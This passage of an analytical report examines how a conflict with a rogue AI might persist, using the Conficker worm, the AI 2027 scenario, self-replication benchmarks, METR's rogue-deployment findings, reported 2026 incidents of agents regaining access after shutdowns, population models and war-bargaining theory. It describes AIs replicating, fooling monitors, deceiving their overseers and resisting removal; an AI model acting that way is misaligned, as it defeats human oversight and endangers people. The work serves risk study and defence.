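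The attackers then abandoned the worm, but it did not go away. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, when Conficker was on more than five million computers. In the median country, the number of infected machines then fell by 37 percent a year. At that rate, five million would fall to about 900,000 by September 2014, when the data end, and Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million machines still infected. If the decline had continued at the same rate, only one infected machine would have been left after roughly another 30 years.

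By then Conficker met the tests for an endemic state. Defenders controlled the channel through which the infected machines could receive commands, and the number of infections was slowly falling. The worm did little direct harm each year. People could have removed it, since free removal tools were available and Microsoft had released a patch before it began to spread, but hardly anyone thought cleaning the last million machines was worth the trouble.

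Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries removed the Conficker worm faster than others. Two North American providers reported that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than use of the old versions of Windows that Conficker ran on. The computers still infected belonged disproportionately to people who were not replacing them.

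Neglected machines can also help a later attacker. The researchers compared Conficker with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more serious network of hijacked computers, and found that 15 percent of the internet addresses with GameOver Zeus also had Conficker. A stricter day-by-day comparison gave 6 percent, still far more than chance would produce. An endemic AI might similarly show which machines a second AI could take over.

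Conficker's creators had stopped working on it, which limits the comparison with a rogue AI. The worm also seems to have stopped growing when it ran out of vulnerable computers. An AI that could discover new weaknesses would not have the same limit, and its numbers would be unlikely to follow such a smooth curve. Conficker is most useful as evidence about how thoroughly people remove such programs. About a million copies remained after six years, even though the worm had been abandoned and had a known cure.

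### Why people might share power with a misaligned AI

In a stalemate, people put up with an AI that they would rather be rid of and that holds something important. They might do so because they cannot remove it. Besides hiding copies of itself, the AI may have its own factories and weapons, or control machinery that people need to respond.

Such an AI would not have to outperform humanity at everything. Its prospects depend on its opponents' strength as well as its own abilities, and by then those opponents might have much better defences than today's, including other AI systems that remain under human control. Rival misaligned AIs might also obstruct it. The AI could therefore keep what it already controls but be unable to take the rest.

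People might also be able to remove the AI but decide not to. It might threaten to retaliate, or removing it might require shutting down power and networks that billions of people depend on. If it ran a country's ports and hospitals well and paid generously for human labour, many people would have a reason to defend it, besides those it had persuaded or blackmailed. Each government might wait for someone else to bear the burden of an attack. And if there were a serious chance that the AI was conscious, some people would object on moral grounds to destroying it.

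Officials should record whether people are unwilling or unable to end the conflict, because unwillingness can disappear suddenly. A massacre could persuade the public to accept a year without networks, but it wouldn't help anyone find hidden copies of the AI. That would require new information or better technology.

Sharing power also requires humans to have some. If the AI could remove every government whenever it liked but had not done so, people would already have lost control. The arrangement counts as a stalemate only if humans, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, could inflict serious losses on the AI for breaking it.

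### A stalemated case: the settlement in *AI 2027*

The example of a stalemate has to come from fiction. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is a story written as a forecast of how advanced AI might develop. One of its appendices states that the story is not a recommendation. The settlement comes in the "slowdown" ending, one of two.

In that ending, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, discovers that its best model has been deceiving its researchers. It shuts the model down and builds safer successors, up to a superintelligent system called Safer-4. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is less careful, and its model DeepCent-2 is secretly misaligned. By mid-2028 DeepCent-2 is part of China's military and advises the Chinese government.

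In July 2028, DeepCent-2 offers Safer-4 a deal without the Chinese leaders' knowledge. It admits that it does not care about China and wants to keep accumulating power, computing hardware and certain kinds of information forever. The two systems divide the resources of space according to their strength. Safer-4 gets most of them because the American side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 lets it do more or less what it wants on Earth.

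Neither AI trusts the other to keep this bargain, so they design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries agree to replace their old chips under a public peace treaty that conceals the real one between the AIs. Not every old chip has to be found, because once a large majority have been replaced, anyone who wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war against the treaty's enforcers.

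The settlement fits the stalemated column fairly well. DeepCent-2 has great influence over China's forces and a guaranteed share of space, while the Americans and Safer-4 hold the rest. The chip replacement keeps either side from gaining an advantage, and the conflict causes almost no harm each year because war has been averted. Neither side could defeat the other without a ruinous fight. Whether such a deal would hold is a question for bargaining theory.

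The term "stalemate" fits worse from China's point of view. Safer-4 reports the whole negotiation to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese leaders only the cover story. Around 2030, China's own AI systems sabotage the government's attempt to suppress protests, and a bloodless coup removes the government. It never takes part in a stalemate, because it loses control before it knows there is a conflict.

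In the scenario's other ending, a misaligned American AI and its Chinese counterparts reach a similar compromise, also through a system called Consensus-1, and humanity dies out. A bargain between two AIs protects people only if at least one of them is bargaining on people's behalf. The slowdown ending's most optimistic assumption may be that the superintelligence negotiating for humans is really on their side.

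Safer-4's loyalty does not make the result good for everyone. Rodriguez and Cox, in a 2026 piece about a successor scenario, describe *AI 2027* as ending in extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". In the slowdown ending, a tiny group of people control the most powerful AIs. If that arrangement proved permanent and destroyed most of humanity's potential, it would be a permanent loss, but a classification of the conflict with a rogue AI would not cover it, because the winners would have caused it, not DeepCent-2.

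The settlement is fictional, so it is not evidence that a stalemate is likely. It does show in some detail how a stalemate might work and how one can look like peace to the public.

### How the states relate to degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues propose a scale for loss of control that runs from Deviation through Bounded to Strict. Most contested, endemic and stalemated conflicts would presumably count as Bounded. The researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Eight of the 12 were Bounded, and the other four, which all ended in human extinction, were Strict.

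Bounded starts at a loss of about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from the one the US government uses for national-level events. This makes mild endemic states hard to classify. If an AI did damage on the scale of Conficker's $72 million fraud and then proved impossible to remove, its cost would make it a Deviation, but a Deviation is supposed to be relatively easy to contain.

Stix and colleagues include the difficulty of stopping the AI from doing further harm in their definition of persistence, which is close to what a student of long conflicts would want to know. But the published scenarios rarely gave enough detail to estimate this difficulty separately, so the researchers used the same economic figure for persistence as for severity, giving every scenario the same score on both axes. They consider this acceptable for the scenarios they plotted, and it may well be. However, a shared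 figure cannot represent an AI that does little damage but lasts for decades, or one that does enormous damage and is gone in a week.

The degrees also tend to depend on how the incident ends. In *CyberChain Reaction*, a scenario discussed by Stix and colleagues, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow. Stix and colleagues classify this as Bounded because people eventually regain control. Halfway through, an official could call the situation contested but could not yet know that it was Bounded.

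The two schemes can be used together, with the degrees used to compare possible disasters before any has happened and the states used to describe a conflict in progress. Stix and colleagues expect further research to produce finer categories, especially within Bounded, and the three states could serve as a first attempt.

### Conflicts that are in several states at once

A conflict with a rogue AI would probably be in different states in different places. The AI might hold one country's data centres and deter attack with a stock of pathogens, which is a stalemate. In a second country it might be fighting for the power grid, which is a contested state, and in a third it might survive on a few thousand neglected computers, which is an endemic state. A single label for the whole world would leave out at least two of these.

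Local labels are more useful for local decisions, such as whether a hospital can reconnect. Even the Conficker worm varied widely between countries. Its peak infection rate ranged from about 0.01 percent of broadband subscribers to over 1 percent, and its yearly decline ranged from about 23 percent to more than 50 percent. An average across countries would have been of little use to a health ministry in a badly infected one.

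However, local labels can mislead people about the global danger. An AI that has reached a truce in one country can use the machines there to support its attack on another. The problem in a third country may be endemic, but only while the AI fails to win elsewhere. To judge the world as a whole, officials should ask whether the AI could take overall control using everything it holds. If it could, and control is shifting anywhere that might affect the result, it seems sensible to call the world contested even if most countries are calm.

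Several AIs could complicate this further. A settlement with one would not bind another with different goals, which might attack while people were disarming under the agreement. Each AI would then need its own entry. Copies of a single system could also diverge after years without contact, so that a promise by one group would not bind the rest.

Governments may also disagree about which state the conflict is in. If one country considers the AI endemic and reopens its networks while its neighbour considers it contested, the neighbour has to defend itself against traffic from a country that has stopped looking for the AI. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted a back channel to China for handling a rogue AI. Agreeing on the state of the conflict would be a good early use for that channel.

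### Whether the labels are too precise

A sceptic could say that this is guesswork made to look scientific. The answers to the four questions depend on the AI's strength and intentions, which people would know least about. Two competent officials could read the same reports and choose different columns. Once one of them writes "endemic" in a briefing, others may treat it as a finding.

Stix and colleagues face the same problem with their degrees. They say that none of the boundaries is exact and that the categories are meant to provide intuitions, yet their chart places each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100. The scale is logarithmic, with the $1.4 billion threshold at 62 and a loss of $550 trillion at 100. The last 38 points therefore cover a roughly 400,000-fold increase in damage, and a reader could badly underestimate the difference between two neighboring dots.

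The labels proposed here have no scores, but this only partly answers the sceptic. An official could partly remedy the problem by reporting a probability for each state instead of choosing one, for example 60 percent contested, 30 percent stalemated and 10 percent endemic. These numbers would also be guesses, but they would at least show the disagreement. The report should also give the date and the answers to the four questions, so that readers can see which answer is weakest.

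Labelling a conflict contested, endemic or stalemated is useful only when the label affects a decision. In the first days of an attack like the one in Robot Insurgency, officials would respond in much the same way whichever label they chose, so choosing one would be a poor use of their time. The label starts to matter when somebody proposes to relax the countermeasures, open negotiations or fund a final campaign to remove the AI.

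Deception is a greater danger than vagueness. A rogue AI has a reason to make a contested conflict look endemic, because it would benefit from seeming weaker than it is. It also has a reason to exaggerate its strength if that would deter an attack and produce a stalemate. Mistaking a weak AI for a strong one could do serious harm by causing years of needless concessions or shutdowns. But officials who wrongly call a conflict endemic may relax the measures that keep the AI from winning. They should therefore require more evidence to call a conflict endemic than to call it contested or stalemated, including evidence that the AI could not have faked, such as a physical count of the machines and factories it could be using.

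## Judging whether a rogue AI could survive efforts to remove it

A conflict with a rogue AI can continue only if the AI survives people's attempts to remove it. That depends largely on how fast it can set up new copies of itself and how fast people can find and disable existing ones. Researchers have measured how well AIs copy themselves in laboratories for several years, and success rates have risen quickly. They know much less about removal because in most of these experiments nobody tries to stop the AI.

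### METR's rogue replication threat model

METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits it with defining agents that "acquire resources and evade shutdown" as a distinct kind of threat.

The scenario begins when a capable model leaves its developer's control, for instance because someone steals it or it copies itself to outside computers. The model obtains money or computing power and uses it to run more copies, which then obtain more. At some point the authorities notice and try to shut the copies down. METR concluded that this would probably be difficult if the copies were competent and widely dispersed. Its researchers disagreed about how many copies there would be.

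The size of a rogue AI population matters as much as how hard it is to shut down. A few hundred copies that nobody can find would be an endemic problem, while a few million might be able to contest control of a country. Copying software costs almost nothing, but the computers to run it are expensive, and companies and criminals with their own AI systems would compete for the same machines. Even so, a population that doubled every few months would soon be large. Nobody could settle the question by experiment in 2024, because the best models could not yet complete every step of replicating on their own.

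### Laboratory tests of copying

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the necessary skills with a set of tests called RepliBench. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) divided the problem into obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, installing them on new computers, and persisting there for long periods. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks and found no credible threat of self-replication at the time. The models managed many of the components but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up agents that would reliably keep running. This was fairly reassuring, because persistence is the most important skill for surviving removal.

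Air and colleagues report that the replication capability AISI measured with RepliBench rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that the improvement appeared "only in controlled, simplified environments", and AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. RepliBench scores each skill separately, whereas a rogue AI would need all of them in sequence, so a score of 60 percent does not mean a 60 percent chance of surviving on the internet. If a rogue AI had to complete four independent steps and succeeded at each 60 percent of the time, it would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time.

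Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence by instructing models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working AI on it, along with the software it needed to act as an agent. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. Neither had access to its own weights, so both installed a copy of Qwen, a model that anyone can download. A small Qwen model that installed itself succeeded in 33 percent of its runs. In a separate trial, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction.

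The servers were easy targets because each had a single simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and the instruction specified which server to attack. A target also needed a powerful graphics processor, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

Their figures support this. Copying takes 30 to 60 minutes, so a model could make one attempt an hour. The success rate fell to 6 percent by the third server in some chains, but even at that rate the model would produce a new copy about every 17 hours. It could keep trying until it ran out of vulnerable machines.

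These experiments provide little evidence about whether a rogue AI could be removed, because nobody was defending the servers. The closest figure Air and colleagues give is the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, which one security firm put at 10 days in 2024. Detection ought to be possible, since copying a model means moving very large files and starting programs that use a lot of computing power, but ordinary AI companies do both every day, so the activity might not stand out.

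Developers have not tightened their safety policies to match these results. Anthropic originally listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but Air and colleagues note that the 2026 version of its policy no longer does. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category that does not delay releases.

### Small models on cheap devices

If a rogue AI needed powerful processors, defenders would have fewer machines to search. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, argue that this advantage may not last. They work at Anthropic and tested whether small models could run on cheap household electronics such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model working on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried.

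Models of up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they have to carry them out in sequence. Larger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match those larger models by the end of 2026. The population might double only every few days, which is slow for a computer worm, but it would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

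This is an extrapolation from tests that had some security steps removed, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the paper was interesting but had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider the scenario but warned against treating it as a prediction. Both reactions seem fair, because the tests show that the hardware obstacle is weaker than many people assumed, but not that a population would last once manufacturers and internet providers worked against it.

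The models that could spread most easily are also among the least capable. A thousand copies of a small model on television boxes could be a lasting nuisance, but they would be less capable than one leading model in a data centre. Spreading is harder for large models. Air and colleagues point out that a rogue one would have to get its weights out or recreate them, and might then need specialized hardware to run. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) judged it technically and economically infeasible at present for large models to reproduce by training a new model on their own output.

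Small copies could get around this by capturing better hardware. Geo News reports that Anthropic raised the possibility of small models reaching processors in data centres. If that worked, an endemic problem could become a contested one, so defenders would have good reason to protect the data centres even if they had given up on the television boxes.

### Rogue agents inside AI companies

People have a large advantage when the AI is still on its developer's machines. METR examined this case in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, using its access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the finding that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. However, they could not have hidden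 a sizeable one from an active investigation or made it withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down.

METR found agents much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent than at engineering. The best models also needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, and human and automated monitors can read that reasoning. The monitors varied in quality. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, much as they can read a model's reasoning.

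This is probably the best available judgement on whether a rogue AI could survive removal, and it rests on far more access than outsiders normally get. But it covers systems from February and March 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. It also concerns machines that the company owns and can switch off, and the company could not shut down a copy running on someone else's computer.

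The words "high-priority" also matter, because an agent might survive for quite a while if nobody thought it was worth a serious effort to remove it. Something like this happened at OpenAI a few months later.

### What remained after the shutdowns of July 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working from OpenAI's test environment. OpenAI's technical report describes two attempts to stop their activity, the first of which failed within days.

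A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that agents had taken over an internal service that supplied software packages. Over that day and the next, they took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and added new restrictions. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to exchange messages through the same kind of service and had reached the internet.

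OpenAI restarted the tests itself, so this could happen without any agent surviving the clean-up. The internal research model behind most of the activity had been in training while agents were using an earlier message board, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded this sort of improvised communication. The model still had those habits after the clean-up, and the service still had undiscovered flaws.

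On 19 July, agents running on a different model found security keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. AISI seems to have seen something similar in one of its own tests. SecurityBrief UK reports that separate agents appeared to collaborate by reusing material left in public places. This complicates the definition of eradication, because a leftover key is not a copy of an AI but could still help the next one gain access.

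The second attempt was much more thorough. Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI blocked the test altogether and began rebuilding the compromised systems. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked away the weights. They then found one more version, which was handling little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

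Staff had apparently missed this last version, although they owned the machines and the whole company was involved in the response. OpenAI does not suggest that it was hiding. People searching other people's computers for an AI that was hiding would presumably miss more. There is also little independent evidence about this stage. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers nothing after 13 July, a week before the main shutdown.

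Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three smaller breaches, which the company found when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its models had broken into the systems of three organizations, but none of them copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and there was no rogue copy left to hunt. In one case, a model had published a malicious software package. The package registry's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 systems, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a company's infrastructure.

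The earliest of these breaches dated from April, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Nobody looked for about three months, but removal was quick once somebody did.

These incidents fit METR's judgement that agents on a company's own machines could not withstand a determined shutdown. They are weak evidence about a rogue AI trying to survive, because these agents were trying to solve test problems rather than to keep running. OpenAI found little sign that the agents had tried to thwart human reviewers. A system trying to avoid removal might have spent those weeks preparing for the shutdown.

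### A population model of copying and removal

The race between copying and removal resembles the growth of an animal population under hunting, and biologists have a simple equation for that:

**dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − dN**

N is the number of working copies, and dN/dt is how fast that number changes. The copying rate b is the number of new copies each existing copy makes per month when suitable machines are plentiful. People disable copies at the removal rate d, so the average copy lasts 1/d months. K is the resource limit, the number of copies the available machines could support. As N approaches K, the term in brackets shrinks towards zero and copying slows.

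Suppose each copy makes 0.2 new copies a month, and people remove copies at a rate of 0.3 per copy per month. While the population is far below K, it shrinks by about 10 percent a month, so 1,000 copies take about 69 months to fall to about one. If the removal rate is only 0.15, the population instead moves towards the level at which copying and removal balance. Setting dN/dt to zero gives that level as N = K(1 − d/b), which is a quarter of K.

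| Monthly removal rate (copying rate 0.2) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | Settles at half of K |
| 0.15 | Settles at a quarter of K |
| 0.19 | Settles at a twentieth of K |
| 0.25 | 1,000 copies fall to about one in 138 months |
| 0.30 | 1,000 copies fall to about one in 69 months |
| 0.50 | 1,000 copies fall to about one in 23 months |

These rates are invented, because nobody has measured them for a rogue AI, but the table illustrates a threshold. Removing copies slightly faster than they multiply eventually eliminates them, while removing them slightly more slowly leaves a small population that lasts indefinitely. Officials who had cut the population to a twentieth of its potential size might think they had nearly won, but they could stay in that position for decades.

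In the equation, securing vulnerable machines lowers K, which shrinks the surviving population but does not eliminate it unless K becomes tiny. Otherwise, to eradicate the AI, people have to push the removal rate above the copying rate, either by finding copies faster or by making it harder for each copy to produce another. Cutting networks makes copying harder, which is one reason it is a tempting form of containment despite the damage it causes.

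Zhou and Freeman's estimate implies much faster copying than the table does. If the number of copies doubled every five days without interference, people would have to disable the average copy within about a week just to stop the growth. The median time to detect an intrusion is 10 days, which would be too slow, and that figure is for companies with security staff, while hardly anybody monitors devices like smart ovens.

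Chance matters when there are few copies. In the shrinking example, an average of one copy is left by month 69. But if copying and removal happen at random at the given rates, there is about a 72 percent chance that none are left and a 28 percent chance that some are. The chance that all copies are gone reaches 99 percent at about month 104. Verifying that they are gone is a separate problem.

Chance can also help the defenders early on. With a removal rate of 0.15, a single escaped copy and all its descendants have a 75 percent chance of dying out, even though the population would grow on average. For ten escaped copies, the chance that every line dies out is less than 6 percent. This is a good argument for acting while there are few copies, even if people can't yet find them reliably.

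### Where the population model fails

The equation assumes that people disable copies one at a time, at a steady rate. Real removals would be correlated, because a single software update or one cloud provider's decision could disable thousands of copies together. Correlated removals might end the conflict much sooner than the equation predicts if every copy depended on the same flaw, but they could also mislead people about their progress. Suppose a yearly campaign disables 90 percent of the copies in a day and nobody removes any for the rest of the year. At a copying rate of 0.2, the survivors multiply elevenfold before the next campaign, so the population ends the year about 10 percent larger than it was before the campaign.

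Removal rates would also vary from place to place, so an average rate can be misleading. Imagine 900 copies on well-run machines, where the removal rate is 0.5 a month, and 100 on neglected machines, where it is 0.1. The average removal rate is 0.46, more than twice the copying rate, and the equation would predict that the AI is nearly gone within about two years. But if copies mostly spread to machines like their own, the group on neglected machines grows the whole time. The total falls by about 70 percent in the first eight months, and officials who looked only at the total would probably think the removal effort was working. The total then rises, and after two years there are more copies than at the start.

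The AI might also adapt, which would change the rates. Removal by itself favours the copies that are hardest to remove, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Hintze found that small language models can evolve under selection and adapt to narrow niches, but that selection also lowers their mutation rate, possibly to zero, which may eventually stop them from evolving. Deliberate adaptation would be faster. OpenAI's agents took only a few days to find a new route after the first clean-up, although they weren't trying to survive. The equation also counts only working copies, so the population would appear to collapse if the AI went dormant.

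People adapt as well. They can patch machines, share descriptions of what they have found, and use their own AI systems in the search. The removal rate might be far higher in the second year of a conflict than in the first, and it is hard to predict which side would learn faster. This uncertainty is perhaps the biggest reason to distrust any long-term projection from the equation, including the optimistic rows of the table.

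A rogue AI that needs an entire data centre might exist in only one or two places, so averages over thousands of copies would not apply to it. It would survive if it could get itself running somewhere else before people found and disabled its current site. The main things to estimate are how many sites could run it, who controls them, and how long a move would take. These would be easier to find out than the copying rate of a hidden population of AIs, since governments can list and inspect large data centres. But if the AI controlled the site's power supply and physical defences, people could know where it was and still be unable to remove it.

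## Judging whether a standoff would last

A standoff with a rogue AI lasts as long as both sides would rather keep what they have than fight for more. Political scientists have studied why states fight when both would be better off making a deal, and their answers are probably the best available guide to how a standoff with an AI might break down.

### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two players dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. War between states is similar, because it destroys things the sides could have shared.

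Suppose that an AI and humanity dispute resources worth 1 in total. The AI would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the AI c_A and humans c_H. The AI can expect p − c_A from fighting, and humans can expect 1 − p − c_H. Both sides therefore prefer peace if the AI's share lies between

**p − c_A and p + c_H**

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs of war, so some acceptable deal exists whenever war is costly. This assumes that the two sides can divide the resources finely and that neither likes to gamble for all or nothing. Fearon thinks few state leaders have liked such gambles, but nobody knows what attitude to risk an AI would learn in training.

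If the AI would win a war half the time and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the total resources by fighting, a standoff can hold while the AI has between 40% and 60% of the resources. If it has only 20%, it would gain by attacking, even if the last few years have been peaceful. An official judging whether a standoff will last should therefore compare what each side has now with what it could expect to have after a war.

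There is nearly always a deal that both sides prefer to war, and Fearon finds two convincing reasons why they might fail to reach it or keep it. Each side may have a reason to hide what it knows about its own strength or resolve, or one side may be unable to commit itself to a deal that it will later want to break. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies Fearon's model to humans and AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. He argues that information failures, shifts in power, and a lack of obvious limits that could keep the fighting from escalating would be especially strong causes of war.

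### Why people might decline to use force

A war with a rogue AI could do very great harm to humans. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. He considers an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers.

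The United States would create the pulse by detonating nuclear weapons in space, which could damage electronics over a wide area below. Buildings shield the equipment inside them, so nobody can know how well this would work without a real attack. Vermeer estimates that covering even a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong pulse might take about 150 detonations. The attack could also wreck power grids that people would need to keep fighting, while an AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate with their own weapons. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

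Shutting down the internet would be less drastic, but it has similar problems. The internet has few central points of control, many of the organizations that run it are outside the United States, and a capable AI might find ways to communicate without it. A shutdown would also disrupt financial systems, public safety and industrial controls. Even if it succeeded, it would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and destroy the AI's copies without the internet to coordinate.

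Vermeer limits his analysis to an AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. The argument for such measures is weaker in a standoff, where the AI may do little harm for years unless somebody provokes it. A government could therefore have both options and reasonably use neither, though it might still use force on a smaller scale. If people know where the AI is, Vermeer would rather cut the power to a data centre or a region, and he thinks that countries that had planned together would have more options. He leaves deterrence, coercion and persuasion out of his paper but says they are probably critical to any overall strategy.

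In Fearon's model, higher losses from fighting make a standoff easier to maintain but worse for the side that would suffer more. Suppose humans would win half the time, but war would cause them losses equal to 0.4 of the disputed resources instead of 0.1. They would then accept as little as 0.1 of the resources rather than fight, and an AI that knew this could demand the other 0.9.

### When the two sides misjudge each other

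Humans and the AI may disagree about who would win a war. Suppose the total at stake is worth 1, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, humans put their own chance of winning at 0.7, and the AI puts its chance at 0.6. Humans will not accept less than 0.6, and the AI will not accept less than 0.5, so no division satisfies both. The bargaining range disappears whenever the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus the combined losses from fighting.

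Goldstein gives several reasons to expect this sort of disagreement. A score on an AI benchmark does not translate into a chance of winning a war, biological weapons may do nothing to software, and there would be no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. Goldstein doubts that these difficulties would just leave both sides equally unsure without disagreeing, because an AI may analyse evidence very differently from humans. He also expects some leaders to think of AI systems as docile tools and treat their own victory as certain.

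The two sides could in principle tell each other how strong they are, but each has a reason to lie. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. The Russians underestimated the Japanese forces, and Japan could not convince them otherwise. The Russians had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI that had found a flaw in a power grid's software would be in the same position, because engineers could repair the flaw once the AI demonstrated it.

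A rational AI might also accept some risk of war to get a better deal. Suppose it makes one demand, which humans can accept or fight. It knows that it would win a war half the time and suffer harm of 0.1. It knows only that the harm to humans would be between 0 and 0.5, with all values equally likely. Humans would always accept a demand for 0.5. If the AI demands 0.7, humans fight only if the harm to them would be less than 0.2, which has a 40 percent chance. The AI can then expect 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58. No other demand has a higher expected value, so a purely selfish AI would accept a 40 percent chance of war. If it knew that the harm to humans would be between 0 and 0.2, its best demand would carry a 25 percent chance of war. If the range was no wider than 0 to 0.1, it would take no risk at all.

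Diplomacy may not do much to prevent war. In the version of this game that Fearon analyses, letting humans say anything they like before the demand doesn't change the risk of war, because they would claim that they would suffer little from war whether or not that was true. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) report in *Causes of War*, a survey of later research, that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the two sides have different information about the balance of power.

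A standoff that follows a period of fighting should be safer in this respect than the period before the first attack, because each side has seen some of what the other can do. But that knowledge goes out of date if the AI is gaining new abilities. Leaders may also learn slowly. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took an opponent's firmness as a sign that their own side was less likely to win, although they often revised their view of how willing the opponent was to fight.

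### A two-period example of shifting power

Even if both sides agree about who would win today, they may expect that to change. Goldstein thinks the AI would usually be the side gaining strength. AI systems improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, some of their abilities appear suddenly, and they may increasingly help to improve themselves.

Suppose the standoff has two periods, and the disputed resources are worth 1 in each. The winner of a war in the first period gets all the resources in both periods, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Humans have a 0.8 chance of winning now, but their chance will fall to 0.3 in the second period. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to them. If they keep the peace, the most the AI can offer them in the first period is all of that period's resources, worth 1. A war in the second period would be over that period's resources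 alone, with the same loss to each side, so a settlement that both sides prefer to war would give humans between 0.2 and 0.4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.4 to humans, so they attack in the first period.

War leaves both sides worse off than a binding agreement would. If the AI could bind itself to leave humans 0.6 in the second period, humans would get 1.6 from peace, and the AI would get 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it can expect from a war now. But when the second period came, the AI could expect 0.6 from fighting, so it would have no reason to accept 0.4. Humans can predict this, so they would not believe the promise.

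If humans' chance of winning falls only to 0.5, the result depends on who gets the best terms when the two sides bargain in the second period. Peace is worth 1.6 to humans if they do and 1.4 if the AI does.

| Humans' later chance of winning | War now | Peace if the AI sets the later terms | Peace if humans set the later terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Humans attack |
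| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Depends on who sets the terms |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | Humans keep the peace |

Fearon assumes that the side gaining strength sets the terms, in which case humans would attack in the middle row too. His own version of the example has no last period. If the AI is the rising side, humans attack when

**δp₂ − p₁ > c_H(1 − δ)²**

p₁ and p₂ are the AI's chances of winning before and after the shift, and δ is how much each side values next year's resources relative to this year's. If δ is 0.95 and p₁ is 0.2, a p₂ of 0.23 is enough to make humans attack, even if the war does them damage equal to five years of all the disputed resources. The damage makes little difference because an AI that sets the later terms would leave humans no better off than if they fought later, so waiting mostly postpones the loss.

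Historically, leaders seem to have been much less willing to start wars than the model implies. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, though the monopoly was bound to end. Fearon thinks that German leaders' fear of growing Russian power in 1914 only made them more willing to risk a war and did not cause the war by itself. The model leaves out the possibility that leaders doubt a forecast of decline or refuse to start a war for moral reasons. The inequality is better evidence about the direction of the pressure than about how soon a war would start.

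### If the AI is the side growing weaker

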